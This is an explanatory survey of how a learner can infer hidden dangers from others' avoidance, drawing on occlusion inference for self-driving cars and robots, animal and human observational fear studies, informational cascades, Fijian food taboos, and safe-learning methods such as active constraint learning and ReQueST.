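A learner may also know about dangers from *pretraining*, in which a model learns from large collections of text or video before it sees any demonstrations. These collections can describe or show harm. A newcomer who has read the Wisconsin notice knows that underground springs thin the ice, and can be wary of a spring on a map even if nobody has ever walked near it.

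Prior knowledge can fill the gap left by the footprints, but the newcomer is then no longer learning from avoidance alone. Suppose the newcomer has read that most bays with a spring have thin ice, and the map shows a spring in the north bay. The walks to the huts add nothing to this, so everything the newcomer knows about the bay comes from the reading and the map, and ultimately from people who found thin ice.

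The two sources can also work together. If walkers detour around a spring, the newcomer's reading suggests a reason that the footprints alone would not. The detour also supports the reading and suggests that local people take springs seriously, which is a reason to be more careful at other springs on the lake.

To separate a model's prior knowledge from what it learns from demonstrations, researchers could ask a pretrained model to identify dangers before it sees any demonstrations. It cannot have learned those dangers from the demonstrators. The researchers could then train a second model from scratch on the same demonstrations to find out how much avoidance teaches without prior knowledge.

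Pretraining helps only if the model applies its general knowledge to the scene in front of it. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MiraBench* with 12 versions of world models, including general video generators that take written instructions. The researchers changed actions that would have succeeded into ones that should fail, for instance by loosening the robot's grip or making it let go too early. False predictions of success were common across the models, and larger models did not reliably follow the actions better. The general video generators were probably trained on many videos of falling objects, but they did not always predict a fall when the robot let go.

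DreamDojo, another example, was trained on a large amount of first-person video of people. Yet when Zhao and colleagues tested it, its predictions of how objects would move were slightly worse than simply repeating the first frame.

To reveal a danger, general knowledge also has to connect with something the learner can observe. A newcomer who knows that springs thin the ice, but has no map of the springs, can't tell whether there is a spring under the north bay.

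## Inferring hidden dangers from the reactions of drivers and pedestrians

People can infer a hidden danger from the reactions of those who can see it. Suppose two cars approach a pedestrian crossing in neighbouring lanes, and the one slightly ahead blocks the second driver's view of the crossing. When the car ahead brakes for no visible reason, the second driver guesses that someone is stepping into the road and brakes too.

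*People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) turned this guess into a method for self-driving cars. The car keeps an *occupancy map*, which divides the ground around it into cells and gives each cell a probability of being occupied. Cameras and laser scanners fill in the visible cells. The method uses another car's movements as an extra sensor reading to fill in the cells hidden behind that car.

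### Measuring how drivers react

Afolabi and colleagues first collected driving data for which they knew whether a pedestrian was there. Five people drove a simulated car towards a crossing 1,440 times, using a real steering wheel and pedals. In half the trials, a pedestrian came out from behind a bus stop and either walked straight across, waited for the car to slow down, or just stood at the roadside. Nobody appeared in the other half, which discouraged the drivers from braking in anticipation.

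The method then works as follows:

1. Describe each moment by the car's distance from the crossing and its speed and acceleration over the last half second.
2. Sort these descriptions into ten groups of similar behaviour, and treat each group as one action.
3. For each cell in front of the driver, count how often each action occurs when the cell is occupied and when it is empty.
4. On the road, observe the other driver's action and use Bayes' rule to work backwards:

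P(occupied | action) = P(action | occupied) × P(occupied) / P(action)

In their work on constraint inference, Scobee and Sastry also look for the hazard that makes the observed behaviour most likely, but they have to assume a formula for how people choose, whereas Afolabi and colleagues measured how people choose.

This table uses made-up numbers to show how one update affects a hidden cell that starts with a 10 per cent chance of containing a pedestrian.

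| What the other driver does | How often, if the cell is occupied | How often, if it is empty | Chance of a pedestrian after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| Slows gently | 30% | 25% | 12% |
| Keeps a steady speed | 10% | 70% | 1.6% |

For hard braking, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.57. The car records this probability in its map and repeats the process for every other hidden cell. It treats the cells as independent, so one braking driver can raise the probability in several cells even if there is only one pedestrian.

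### Simulated crossings and real ones

In the simulator, the maps were much more accurate when they included the other driver's behaviour. Afolabi and colleagues scored them by how far each cell was from the nearest matching cell in the true map, so lower is better. Maps that included the driver's behaviour averaged 0.169, compared with 1.085 for ordinary maps. Near the end of the approach, the scores were much closer, at 0.289 and 0.377 respectively.

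This comparison slightly favors the method. The score counts every cell with a probability below 0.6 as free, so an ordinary map gets no credit for leaving a hidden cell undecided. The training and test data also came from the same five people.

A second test used 346 video clips filmed from cars in real traffic. The researchers learned how drivers' actions relate to pedestrians' positions, then treated the pedestrians as hidden and tried to locate them. Without information about the driver, the pedestrian's true position had a probability of 0.064.

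| Driver's action | Probability given to the true position |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
| Speeding up | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly at a steady speed | 0.027 |
| Moving fast at a steady speed | 0.002 |

When the car was stopped, the model made the pedestrian's true position four times as probable. When the driver was moving fast, the model gave that position about a thirtieth of its starting probability of 0.064, so it put the pedestrian in the wrong place. Afolabi and colleagues comment that steady driving gives an observer little information and that their data contained few examples of it, but an uninformative action should leave the probability near 0.064.

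### Several explanations and several drivers

A driver at a steady speed may be on an empty road or in flowing traffic. A method that gives one answer for each action has to average the two. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that can represent both possibilities. The network learns 100 typical maps of the area in front of a driver, then uses one second of the driver's movements to estimate how likely each map is. For one driver at a steady speed, it gave almost equal probabilities to a map with traffic ahead and a map with an open lane.

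The researchers trained the model on real traffic at an intersection without signals, from the INTERACTION dataset. The recordings show the traffic from above, so the researchers knew what was in front of every driver. They worked out which vehicles would have been hidden from a particular car.

The method combines maps inferred from several drivers using evidential theory, which distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. With the settings used, if two drivers' maps each give a cell an 80 per cent chance of being occupied, the combined figure is about 92 per cent. In one scene, four visible drivers had all stopped while a hidden car went past, and the combined map correctly marked the area as occupied. But the calculation counts the same evidence twice if the second driver stopped only because the first did, and the same problem arises with walkers who copy each other's detour.

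Itkina and colleagues compared their method with two others. One was the method of Afolabi and colleagues, which they extended to handle several drivers, and the other was a version of it that allows several explanations. The table gives the share of hidden cells that each method classified correctly.

| Method | Occupied cells | Free cells | All cells | All cells, best of three maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
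| Afolabi and colleagues, extended | 83.4% | 68.0% | 68.2% | – |
| The same, with several explanations | 83.8% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| Itkina and colleagues | 66.0% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 77.4% |

The new method has the best overall score because most cells are free. It recognised far fewer of the occupied cells, which are the ones a car could hit, than the older methods did. Itkina and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the older methods' tendency to mark these areas as occupied. The last column shows that the right map is often among the three most likely, but on the road there would be no way to tell which of the three to use.

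### Robots in a crowd

Pedestrians also react to each other. In *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors*, Mun, Itkina and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to cross a space where six people were walking. The robot could see only 3 metres, and less where someone blocked its view. If a person slowed down or swerved, that could mean someone else was nearby.

During training, one network received the complete map and compressed it into a short list of numbers. A second network had to produce the same list from only what the robot had seen over the last second. The robot then used the second network's output to choose its path.

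| Robot | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Limited view, present moment only | 21% |
| Limited view, last second | 18% |
| Limited view, last second, trained to match the complete map | 9% |
| Full view, last second, without the matching | 13% |

Inferring hidden people can't explain all of the halving in the collision rate, because the third robot also did better than the fourth, which could see everyone and had nothing to infer. The matching therefore seems to help a robot learn in other ways too. When Mun and colleagues turned the robot's internal representation back into a map, it scored hardly better on the hidden areas than a map that left them blank (398 against 400, where lower is better). They explain that training prioritised helping the robot navigate over producing an accurate map.

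The simulated people all used the same program to avoid each other, and they ignored the robot. Real people behave less uniformly. In a trial with a physical robot, three people suddenly turned right, and the robot correctly inferred that someone was hidden on the left and avoided that person.

### From one intersection to many roads

Itkina and colleagues tested their network at the intersection where they had trained it, so their results do not show that it would work elsewhere. Lange, Li and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Scene Informer*, used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has about 103,000 traffic scenes. Their model receives a map of the road and the movements of visible vehicles and people. When it received the movements of only those in direct line of sight, it correctly classified 80.5 per cent of occupied points and 72.8 per cent of free ones, compared with 66.7 and 55.0 per cent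 for Itkina and colleagues' method.

Part of this advantage may come from the road map, since a car is more likely to be in a hidden lane than in a hidden garden. But when Lange and colleagues changed the movements of two visible road users and kept the road the same, the model's estimate for a hidden point in the intersection went from probably empty to very probably occupied. The model therefore also uses reactions.

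These percentages still allow many false alarms. Suppose 6 of every 1,000 hidden points are occupied. The model would find about 5 of them and wrongly mark about 270 others, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be right. Rothenhäusler, Mazzola and colleagues (2026), in *Don't double it*, measured a nearly identical precision of 1.84 per cent. Many of the false alarms were duplicates clustered around a real vehicle. Their own model matches each real vehicle to a single prediction during training. They scored both models on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), counting predictions within 2 metres as correct. In the scenes with the most hidden areas, their model scored 0.28 and the earlier one 0.18. In one of their examples, both models missed a car that had never been in view.

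Other recent work uses models that process both video and text. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, collected 523 driving videos in which a visible cue, such as another car braking, came before a hidden hazard appeared. The median gap between cue and hazard was 1.63 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 23 metres. Experts explained how each cue was linked to its hazard, and the researchers trained the models on these explanations.

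For one of the larger models, the score for choosing a good response rose from 0.60 to 0.81 out of 1, but the score for identifying the hazard rose only from 0.36 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. Slowing down is often right even if the model is wrong about what is ahead. However, the researchers selected videos in which the cue preceded a hazard, so the collection can't show how often a car brakes when there is no hazard.

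### Why it works better here than on the lake

In all these experiments, the learner had access to cases where the hazard's position was known. Afolabi and colleagues placed the pedestrian in the simulator themselves. Waymo's labels come from software that can use later frames of a recording to work out where a vehicle was while it was hidden.

A learner can get this information without anyone being hit, because the drivers can all brake in time. But the labels identify what the drivers had to avoid, so the data are not strictly safe-only. It is as if the newcomer had spent the previous winter on another lake, where someone had drilled through the ice and marked every thin patch. After watching how people there walked around the marks, the newcomer could interpret similar detours on an unmarked lake.

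Such labels are also easy to collect in traffic. A hidden pedestrian usually comes into view within seconds, so a guess that one is there can soon be checked. Thin ice looks the same after everyone has walked around it, so their detour doesn't show whether a guess about the ice was right.

The learner can find known kinds of hazard in new places. If a driver brakes for a hole in the road, a model trained on pedestrians may wrongly mark the spot as occupied, but the car behind still slows down. If drivers keep to one side of a bridge because ice falls from it, a model that has not learned to link that reaction to a hazard may classify the road as clear because their speed is steady.

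A learner can infer hidden road users without labelled examples if it starts with assumptions about how people react. Qiu and Fridovich-Keil (2023), in *Inferring Occluded Agent Behavior in Dynamic Games from Noise Corrupted Observations*, assume that everyone wants to reach a destination, keep away from others and save energy. Their program searches for the hidden road user whose presence would best explain how the visible ones move. It can find only road users who behave as these assumptions predict.

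### When the reaction misleads

**The driver has not noticed the pedestrian.** If one driver in five in the illustrative table misses the pedestrian and drives as if the cell were empty, steady driving occurs in 22 per cent of the cases with a pedestrian instead of 10. The true chance of a pedestrian after steady driving is then 3.4 per cent, twice the model's estimate. Hard braking is almost as informative as before, with the chance of a pedestrian at 52 per cent instead of 57.

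Inattention weakens steady driving as evidence of safety more than it weakens braking as evidence of danger. A cautious designer could have the car raise its estimate of the probability of a hazard when others brake, but not lower it when they drive steadily. The car would then lose some useful information. In one of Itkina and colleagues' scenes, for example, a driver who had been waiting to turn left began to move, and the method correctly inferred that the hidden road ahead was clear.

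Drivers also brake for reasons other than pedestrians, such as congestion or a free parking space, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues mention. If drivers on a busy street brake hard 30 per cent of the time when no pedestrian is in the cell, instead of 5 per cent, hard braking raises the probability that a pedestrian is there to only 18 per cent. A model that learned its frequencies on a quiet street would still give 57 per cent.

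*Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses written rules to infer hidden dangers. Under one rule, if a vehicle brakes unexpectedly and the program finds no visible reason, it infers that an unseen object may be crossing in front of that vehicle. In the paper's example, the car brakes hard for a pedestrian it cannot see. Across 387 test scenes, adding the full set of rules raised the score for avoiding collisions from 86.2 to 90.3 out of 100. That result covers 27 types of risk, so it does not show how well this rule works by itself. If the cameras miss a red light, the program may infer a pedestrian who isn't there. It may also overlook a real pedestrian if it sees a red light and treats that as the only reason for the braking.

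If no driver is nearby, there is no reaction to observe and the probability stays at 10 per cent. Planners can then assume there is a vehicle in the hidden area and prepare for the worst. *Don't double it* describes early versions of this approach that assumed an endlessly long vehicle coming out at top speed, which could bring a car to a standstill in dense traffic. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) also notes that such methods often overestimate the risk. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) keeps only the hypothetical vehicles that could have stayed out of sight in all the earlier frames. For example, if the car's sensors showed an empty lane a moment ago, a parked lorry cannot be there now.

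Until the hidden area comes into view, Qiu and Fridovich-Keil's planner chooses actions that balance the case with a hidden road user against the case without one, according to how likely each is. It then follows the plan for whichever case turns out to be true. This works only if the hazard becomes visible before it is too late to stop, which is usually true for a driver approaching a blind corner slowly enough but not for a walker approaching the north bay.

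## What people and animals learn from watching others avoid

Monkeys that grow up in a laboratory are usually not afraid of snakes. In the 1980s, the psychologists Susan Mineka and Michael Cook and their colleagues let six young laboratory-raised monkeys watch their wild-raised parents react to snakes. Five of the six came to fear snakes too, although they had never seen a snake bite anyone (Cameron, Schlund and Dymond, 2015, *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*).

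They did see more than avoidance, though. A frightened monkey retreats to the back of the cage, grimaces, clutches the bars and raises its fur. It also won't take food if a snake lies in front of it. Only this last behavior resembles the walkers' detour, because the monkey gives up a reward. The newcomer's task would be much easier if people on the lake screamed whenever they came near the patch.

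In further experiments, Mineka and Cook found that observers became more frightened the more fear the other monkey showed. The other monkey's fear upset all the observers in the first session, but in later sessions it upset only those that could see the snake, while the rest got used to it. Another animal's fear is therefore alarming at first even without a visible cause, but the observers probably had to see the snake to learn what to fear. One session was enough for them to learn to fear snakes.

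Rats can also pick up fear from each other. In *Social transmission of Pavlovian fear*, Jones, Riha and colleagues (2013) taught one rat from each cage to expect a shock after a tone, then returned it to the test chamber with a cage mate, which again had a frightened companion to watch.

### Snakes and flowers

How much an observer learns also depends on what the other animal seems to fear. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, filmed monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one. They edited the films so that the monkeys seemed to react either to a smaller toy snake or to artificial flowers. The monkeys' behavior was identical in both versions. In each frightening scene, the filmed monkey left a treat untouched for a full minute, although it reached over wooden blocks for the same treat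 within three seconds.

Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched either the snake films or the flower films over 12 sessions. The researchers then put a treat behind a toy snake or artificial flowers and timed how long each monkey took to reach for it. Monkeys that had watched the snake films hesitated much longer than before, while those that had watched the flower films reached as quickly as before. The published statistics imply a partial eta squared of about 0.26, meaning this difference accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation left after other effects are set aside. A second experiment with 20 monkeys gave the same result with a toy crocodile in place of the snake and a toy rabbit in place of the flowers.

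The monkeys could learn about flowers. In an earlier experiment, they learned about as fast from filmed flowers as from filmed snakes when either signalled a reward. They had never encountered either before, so the difference cannot come from their own experience. *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka, 2001) proposes that evolution left primates ready to fear things that threatened their ancestors.

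This readiness can be thought of as a prior probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a monkey initially gives snakes a 1 in 10 chance of being dangerous and flowers a 1 in 10,000 chance, and that the film multiplies the odds of danger by 100. The chance rises to 92 per cent for snakes but only to 1 per cent for flowers. The same film could therefore convince a monkey that snakes are dangerous but not that flowers are.

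Such a prior speeds up learning about old dangers but slows learning about new ones. Cook and Mineka point out that few people have phobias of electrical outlets or guns. A monkey with this bias could miss a poisonous flower, and the monkeys in the experiment learned to fear rubber toys. Not all animals have the bias. Askew notes that non-primates learn fairly easily, by watching others, to avoid things with no history of being dangerous.

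What an observer has seen before also affects how much fear it learns. Monkeys that first watched another monkey behave calmly around snakes later learned less fear from a frightened one, or none at all, according to *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*. Similarly, a newcomer who had watched people cross the patch all winter might give little weight to one person's detour, which would be a mistake if a crack had opened overnight.

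### What human observers see

In many experiments with people, the observers see someone else being harmed. In *Vicarious conditioned fear acquisition and extinction in child–parent dyads*, 83 children aged 8 to 12 watched a film of their parent receiving electric shocks after one signal but not after another. When the children later saw the signals, their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rose more in response to the first. Kang (2025) reports that 44 people became better at learning to avoid threats after watching others experience them. Because the observers in these experiments saw the harm, the results do not show whether people can learn from watching avoidance alone.

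Cameron, Schlund and Dymond studied how avoidance spreads to similar things. They showed participants circles of different sizes and gave them a shock after one size, either the largest or the smallest, but never after the opposite one. Half the participants then read how to cancel a shock with a mouse click, and the other half watched a film of a man doing it. The man still received four shocks on trials where he could not cancel them. In the test, which included three sizes in between, the 50 participants in the final analysis avoided the circles this often:

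| Circle | After instructions | After watching |
|---|---|---|
| The safe one | 40% | 30% |
| Close to the safe one | 30% | 44% |
| Midway | 40% | 46% |
| Close to the dangerous one | 60% | 64% |
| The dangerous one | 62% | 72% |

The effect of size was substantial (partial eta squared = 0.21), and the two groups did not differ reliably. But the participants already knew from their own shocks which circle was dangerous, so they learned from the film only what to do about it. Avoiding also took just one click, which may be why they often avoided even the safe circle.

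In *Learned, Instructed and Observed Pathways to Fear and Avoidance*, Cameron, Roche and colleagues (2016) tested a situation closer to the newcomer's. Their demonstrator cancelled every shock, so the 26 observers saw only successful avoidance. The observers then avoided about as much as people who had learned by trial and error or from instructions. However, they had received shocks themselves beforehand.

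The same paper describes a 1962 experiment by Berger in which people watched someone's arm jerk. They became afraid only if they believed that a shock had caused the movement. Neither a jerk without a shock nor a shock without a jerk made them afraid. The observers needed an explanation for the reaction, just as the newcomer needs to know whether a detour is meant to avoid ice or wind.

### When avoidance costs something

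In these experiments, avoiding meant giving up almost nothing. *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans* tested avoidance that required a sacrifice. The 89 participants watched films of a man in headphones looking at a yellow or a blue doorbell. His face showed that he had heard an unpleasant sound in four of the six films with one colour and in none of the films with the other. He was showing fear in response to actual harm, so this study does not test learning from avoidance alone either.

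The next day, the participants crossed a grid on a screen 20 times, each time through one of two doors with those doorbells. Using the door with the safe colour took at least one extra step. On the first crossing, 52 per cent used the safe door, 32 per cent used the threatening door and 16 per cent tried both. Thirteen people avoided the threatening door on all 20 crossings, and six never avoided it. People who found the threatening colour more unpleasant avoided that door more. Everyone had seen the films, so we cannot tell how many would have chosen the longer route without seeing them.

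It would be hard to infer from these routes where the dangers lie. People who chose the safe door took about 1.1 more steps than those who chose the other door, but almost half of that difference was linked to keeping close to the walls. Rats also keep close to walls in open spaces, where they are exposed to predators. A learner that assumed people take the shortest safe route could therefore mistake the harmless middle of the grid for a hazard.

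People also used the threatening door more often when the whole crossing was longer, although the safe door still added only one step. Adding the same number of steps to both routes doesn't change the probabilities in Scobee and Sastry's formula. But people seem to have been less willing to detour when they already had a long way to go, so the same hazard would show less clearly in their routes on a long walk than on a short one.

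### The closest tests of avoidance alone

In Lindström and Olsson's picture experiment, described at the beginning, volunteers saw only another person's choices. But they already knew from the warning about shocks that there was something to avoid, whereas the newcomer must work this out alone.

Children start learning from other people's fear very early. *Watch and Learn* (Skversky-Blocq, Haaker and Shechner, 2021) reviews experiments in which 12-month-old infants and 15- to 20-month-old toddlers learned to fear and avoid things after seeing their mothers' frightened faces. The mothers showed their fear, so the children did not have to infer it from what their mothers chose.

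Shari Liu and colleagues tested something closer to that inference in *Dangerous Ground* (2022). Infants aged 12 to 15 months watched an animated character jump over trenches of different depths. Although they never saw it fall, they expected it to choose the less dangerous jump. If it risked a deeper trench for one goal than for another, they also inferred that it preferred that goal. But the infants could see how deep each trench was, and used that to work out what the character wanted. The newcomer has to reason in the opposite direction, from what people want to a danger nobody can see.

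None of these experiments reproduces the newcomer's problem exactly. To do so, researchers would need observers with no reason to suspect danger, and a calm demonstrator who repeatedly took a longer route for no visible reason. They could then see which way the observers went when left alone.

### Avoiding a danger that has gone

Avoidance shows what the avoider believes, which may be wrong or out of date. Lindström and colleagues later found that learning about threats from others can help or harm people's decisions, depending on whether the information is accurate (summarised in Bownds, 2019).

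In the 1950s, Richard Solomon and colleagues taught dogs to avoid a strong shock by jumping over a barrier. The shock came through the floor on the dog's side ten seconds after a signal, and the dogs soon learned to jump before it came. When the researchers switched the shock off, many of the dogs kept jumping, some for hundreds of trials.

As in the problem of the two lakes, a dog that always jumps in time has the same experience whether the shock is on or off. It would have to stay put to find out. The researchers forced some dogs to stay by blocking the jump with a glass barrier, but even that did not end the habit in all of them.

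Someone who watched only the jumping would see healthy animals make the effort every time, and would infer that they were avoiding a shock, though the shock no longer existed. Watching longer would make the observer more confident but no more accurate.

People can also keep avoiding something when they don't need to. *Safe From Harm* (Dymond, Schlund and colleagues, 2012) notes that avoidance leaves few opportunities to discover that it is unnecessary. In the doorbell experiment, the unpleasant sound never came during the crossings, but participants could discover this only by using the threatening door, and 13 of them always avoided it.

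### The hot stove effect

A person can also form a false belief about something through bad luck and then keep it by avoiding that thing. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose the ice under a shortcut is solid. On half the days the shortcut saves ten minutes, and on the other half drifting snow makes it six minutes slower than the usual route, so on average it saves two minutes. A walker tries it and keeps using it unless he has lost time overall.

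1. On the first day, there is a 50 per cent chance that he loses six minutes and gives up for good.
2. If he gained ten minutes instead, he goes again. After the second day he is ahead by either 20 minutes or four, so he carries on.
3. If he was only four minutes ahead, a bad third day leaves him two minutes behind, and he gives up. The chance of this sequence is 12.5 per cent.

So after three days, there is a 62.5 per cent chance that he has abandoned a route that would have saved him time.

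The first day is as likely to make him too optimistic as too pessimistic. If he is too optimistic, he keeps taking the shortcut, and his average falls towards the true two minutes. If he is too pessimistic, he stays away and never gets the experience that would correct him, so his mistake lasts.

Having several walkers does not necessarily help. If they all start on the same day, they meet the same snow, so the chance that all of them have given up after three days is still 62.5 per cent. A newcomer who arrives on the fourth day and knows that the shortcut saves two minutes on average sees everyone avoid it, and may conclude that the ice is thin. That conclusion rests on a wrong idea of how much time the walkers think the shortcut saves.

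### Twenty avoiders and one look at the ice

Copying can spread a single mistake through a whole town, even if everyone reasons well. Suppose a patch of ice has a 50 per cent chance of being thin. Each walker takes a quick look, which is right two times in three, and goes round if they judge the chance of thin ice to be above 40 per cent.

The first walker thinks the ice looks thin, which raises the chance that it is thin to 67 per cent, so she goes round. The second walker sees her detour but thinks the ice looks solid. His observation cancels hers, which brings the chance back to 50 per cent, and he goes round as well. The third walker can work out that he would have gone round whatever he saw, so she learns nothing from his detour and is in the same position he was in. She goes round too, and so does everyone after her.

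Economists call this an *informational cascade*, a term that Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch introduced in 1992. Twenty people have now avoided the patch, but their detours provide only as much evidence as one look at the ice, so the chance that it is thin is still 67 per cent. A newcomer who mistook the detours for twenty independent judgements would double the odds for each one and put them at about a million to one in favour of thin ice.

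If the ice is solid, the first walker wrongly thinks it is thin one time in three, and then nobody ever crosses. If she instead mistakes thin ice for solid, she steps on it and everyone finds out. Cascades of avoidance last longer than cascades of risk-taking because, while everyone stays off the ice, no safe crossing can show them they were wrong.

In this example, one safe crossing would be enough to end the cascade. But people may keep avoiding something because they fear their neighbours' disapproval. In Karolinska Institutet's account of the picture experiments, Lindström gives the example of a group that forbids a harmless food. Its members may keep to the ban without believing that the food is dangerous, and an outsider who sees them refuse it cannot tell whether they fear the food or the disapproval.

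### Food taboos in Fiji

Some inherited taboos keep people away from a real hazard, even if the people who follow them cannot explain it. In villages in Fiji, pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid certain sea animals, including sharks and moray eels. Large predators like these can accumulate the toxin that causes ciguatera, a form of fish poisoning. Joseph and Natalie Henrich estimated in 2010 that the taboos reduce a woman's chance of fish poisoning by 30 per cent during pregnancy and 60 per cent during breastfeeding. Yet many women could not say what the taboos were for, and others gave reasons unrelated to poison, such as that eating shark would give the baby rough skin.

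A taboo shaped by harm can be accurate even if nobody can explain it correctly. Perhaps women who avoided the most toxic species fell ill less often, and others copied them. The Henrichs' finding that women learned the taboos from their families and from respected people in the village fits this account. Laboratory research adds little on whom people choose to copy, because Skversky-Blocq and colleagues knew of no experiment on learning threats from others that had directly varied the demonstrator's credibility.

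The taboos also apply only to some people, and only some of the time. Everyone else can still eat the fish, so poisonings still occur in the village. This may be an important difference from Solomon's dogs and the walkers in the cascade, who all stayed away and so could never find out whether they were right.

In the Fijian case, older women also teach the taboos in words, so people don't learn them only by watching what others avoid. The Henrichs found that some of the taboos offered no such protection. A daughter who saw only what her mother left uneaten could not tell which ones those were.

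## What a little extra information adds

Besides following footprints, the newcomer at the lake could ask a fisherman to walk a particular route, describe a walk and ask whether it would be safe, watch what people do when the wind blows them off course, or find out where somebody fell in last winter. The risk rises roughly in that order, from a detour by someone who knows the ice to an accident that has already happened.

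### Choosing where the next walk goes

Nobody on the way to the huts has a reason to cross the north bay, but the newcomer can give a fisherman one by asking him to walk from one side of the bay to the other. If the fisherman takes the long way round, he has given up a shorter route to avoid the bay, so the argument from forgone reward applies to the bay.

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate this choice with an algorithm called GP-ACL. It describes the hazard with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate for every point and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The model learns from the places where earlier demonstrations pressed against the hazard's edge, which the algorithm finds with the KKT conditions described earlier. Each round has five steps:

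1. Fit the model to those places.
2. Draw several complete hazards that agree with them but differ elsewhere.
3. On the edge of each drawn hazard, find the point where the model is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should press against the edge at that point.
5. Add the resulting demonstrations to the data and repeat.

Where the guessed hazard bulges outwards, the algorithm draws a line just inside its edge and puts the start and goal where the line leaves the hazard on either side. The direct route would cut through the bulge, so a safe traveller has to go round it. Where the edge curves inwards, the algorithm searches at right angles to the edge instead. The true shape is unknown in advance, so the algorithm tries both methods.

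Qiu and colleagues compared these trips with trips between random points. The table shows how many test points each method wrongly classed as safe or unsafe.

| Test | Random trips | Chosen trips |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle, first hazard | 2.12% | 0.04% |
| Wheeled vehicle, second hazard | 0.88% | 0% |
| Wheeled vehicle, third hazard | 5.08% | 0.44% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped hazard | 5.77% | 0.81% |

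Both methods classified most of each hazard's interior correctly, so the gain came mainly from fewer errors near the edges.

The chosen trips may require only tiny detours, though. For example, if the start and goal are on the edge of a round patch with a radius of 5 m, and the straight line between them passes at most half a metre inside the edge, they are 4.36 m apart and the shortest way round is 4.51 m. That 3.5 per cent detour is clear evidence if the demonstrator always takes the shortest safe path, as the simulated ones did, but no evidence if the demonstrator is a person whose routes can be 10 per cent longer than necessary. A newcomer who watches people should ask for a trip straight across the middle, where going round adds 57 per cent.

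Uncertainty is usually greatest far from the data, so the rule should tend to send demonstrators to places like the north bay, which they may also know least about. GP-ACL accepts a start or goal with only a 55 per cent estimated chance of being safe, or 30 per cent in one of its searches. A fisherman who knows the ice would refuse to start from a thin patch, and the newcomer would learn from his refusal, but one who has never been to the bay might set off. Even if the fisherman goes round, the newcomer still has to work out why, and whether the fisherman is right.

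### Asking about walks that nobody has taken

Asking people about imagined behavior, such as a walk across ice, puts nobody in danger. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called ReQueST that is based on such questions. It trains a model of how the world changes, uses it to invent trajectories, and asks a person to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A second model learns to predict the labels.

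ReQueST looks for four kinds of trajectory: those on which several versions of the label model disagree, those predicted to be very good or very bad, and those unlike anything the person has labelled. The very good ones matter because a program that maximises predicted reward would choose them. By labelling them first, the person can catch a mistaken prediction before the program acts on it.

One test closely resembles the north bay problem. A simulated agent had to reach a goal in a square that also contained a trap. During training it started near the goal, in the opposite corner from the trap, and had no reason to go near the trap. In the test it started near the trap. Learners that received feedback only on places they had visited never found out about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

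Reddy and colleagues set up this test so that their method should succeed. A program that knew exactly where the trap was stood in for the person, and ReQueST could query any position, even one the agent could not have reached from its training start. A simpler learner that queried random positions also improved, but more slowly, so much of the advantage came from being able to query the far corner at all.

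That freedom helps a lot on the lake. Of the 400 squares off every sensible route, four have thin ice. The newcomer could divide the 400 into 20 walks of 20 squares each and ask a knowledgeable fisherman whether each walk is safe. If the four thin squares lie on different walks, he will reject four walks. For each rejected walk, the newcomer asks about half of it, then half of the dangerous half, and so on, which takes at most five more questions. About 40 answers would locate all four hazards, while no number of walks to the usual huts would locate any.

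People can answer questions about danger only if they know the environment. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested ReQueST with real people, who judged danger from what they saw on a screen. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena so that a neural network could learn to predict the view after each movement. Contractors spent another 10 hours watching 700 short generated clips and drawing a curve for each to show how good or bad each moment was.

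The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. A standard program that learned by trial and error collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. Depending on the size of the arena, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, and all of them were contractors' mistakes.

Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the network and collected new curves. The agent's safety did not change significantly. Recordings without accidents were therefore enough for the network to learn how the arena worked, and the contractors' judgements supplied the information about danger. But the contractors could see the edge. The ice in the north bay looked ordinary, so if they had watched an imagined walk across it, their curves would not have shown the danger.

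### Asking for help in unfamiliar places

A learner can also act on its own and ask a mentor for help only when it reaches somewhere unfamiliar. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that plans for the worst among the worlds it considers plausible. They prove that it does at least as well as its mentor and that, with a probability as high as its designer wants, it avoids causing unprecedented events of a chosen class. The agent does not need to know which events are bad. Data that show only safe behaviour suit it, because if nobody has ever fallen through the ice, falling through is unprecedented. But the calculations are feasible only if the agent chooses among very simple models of the world.

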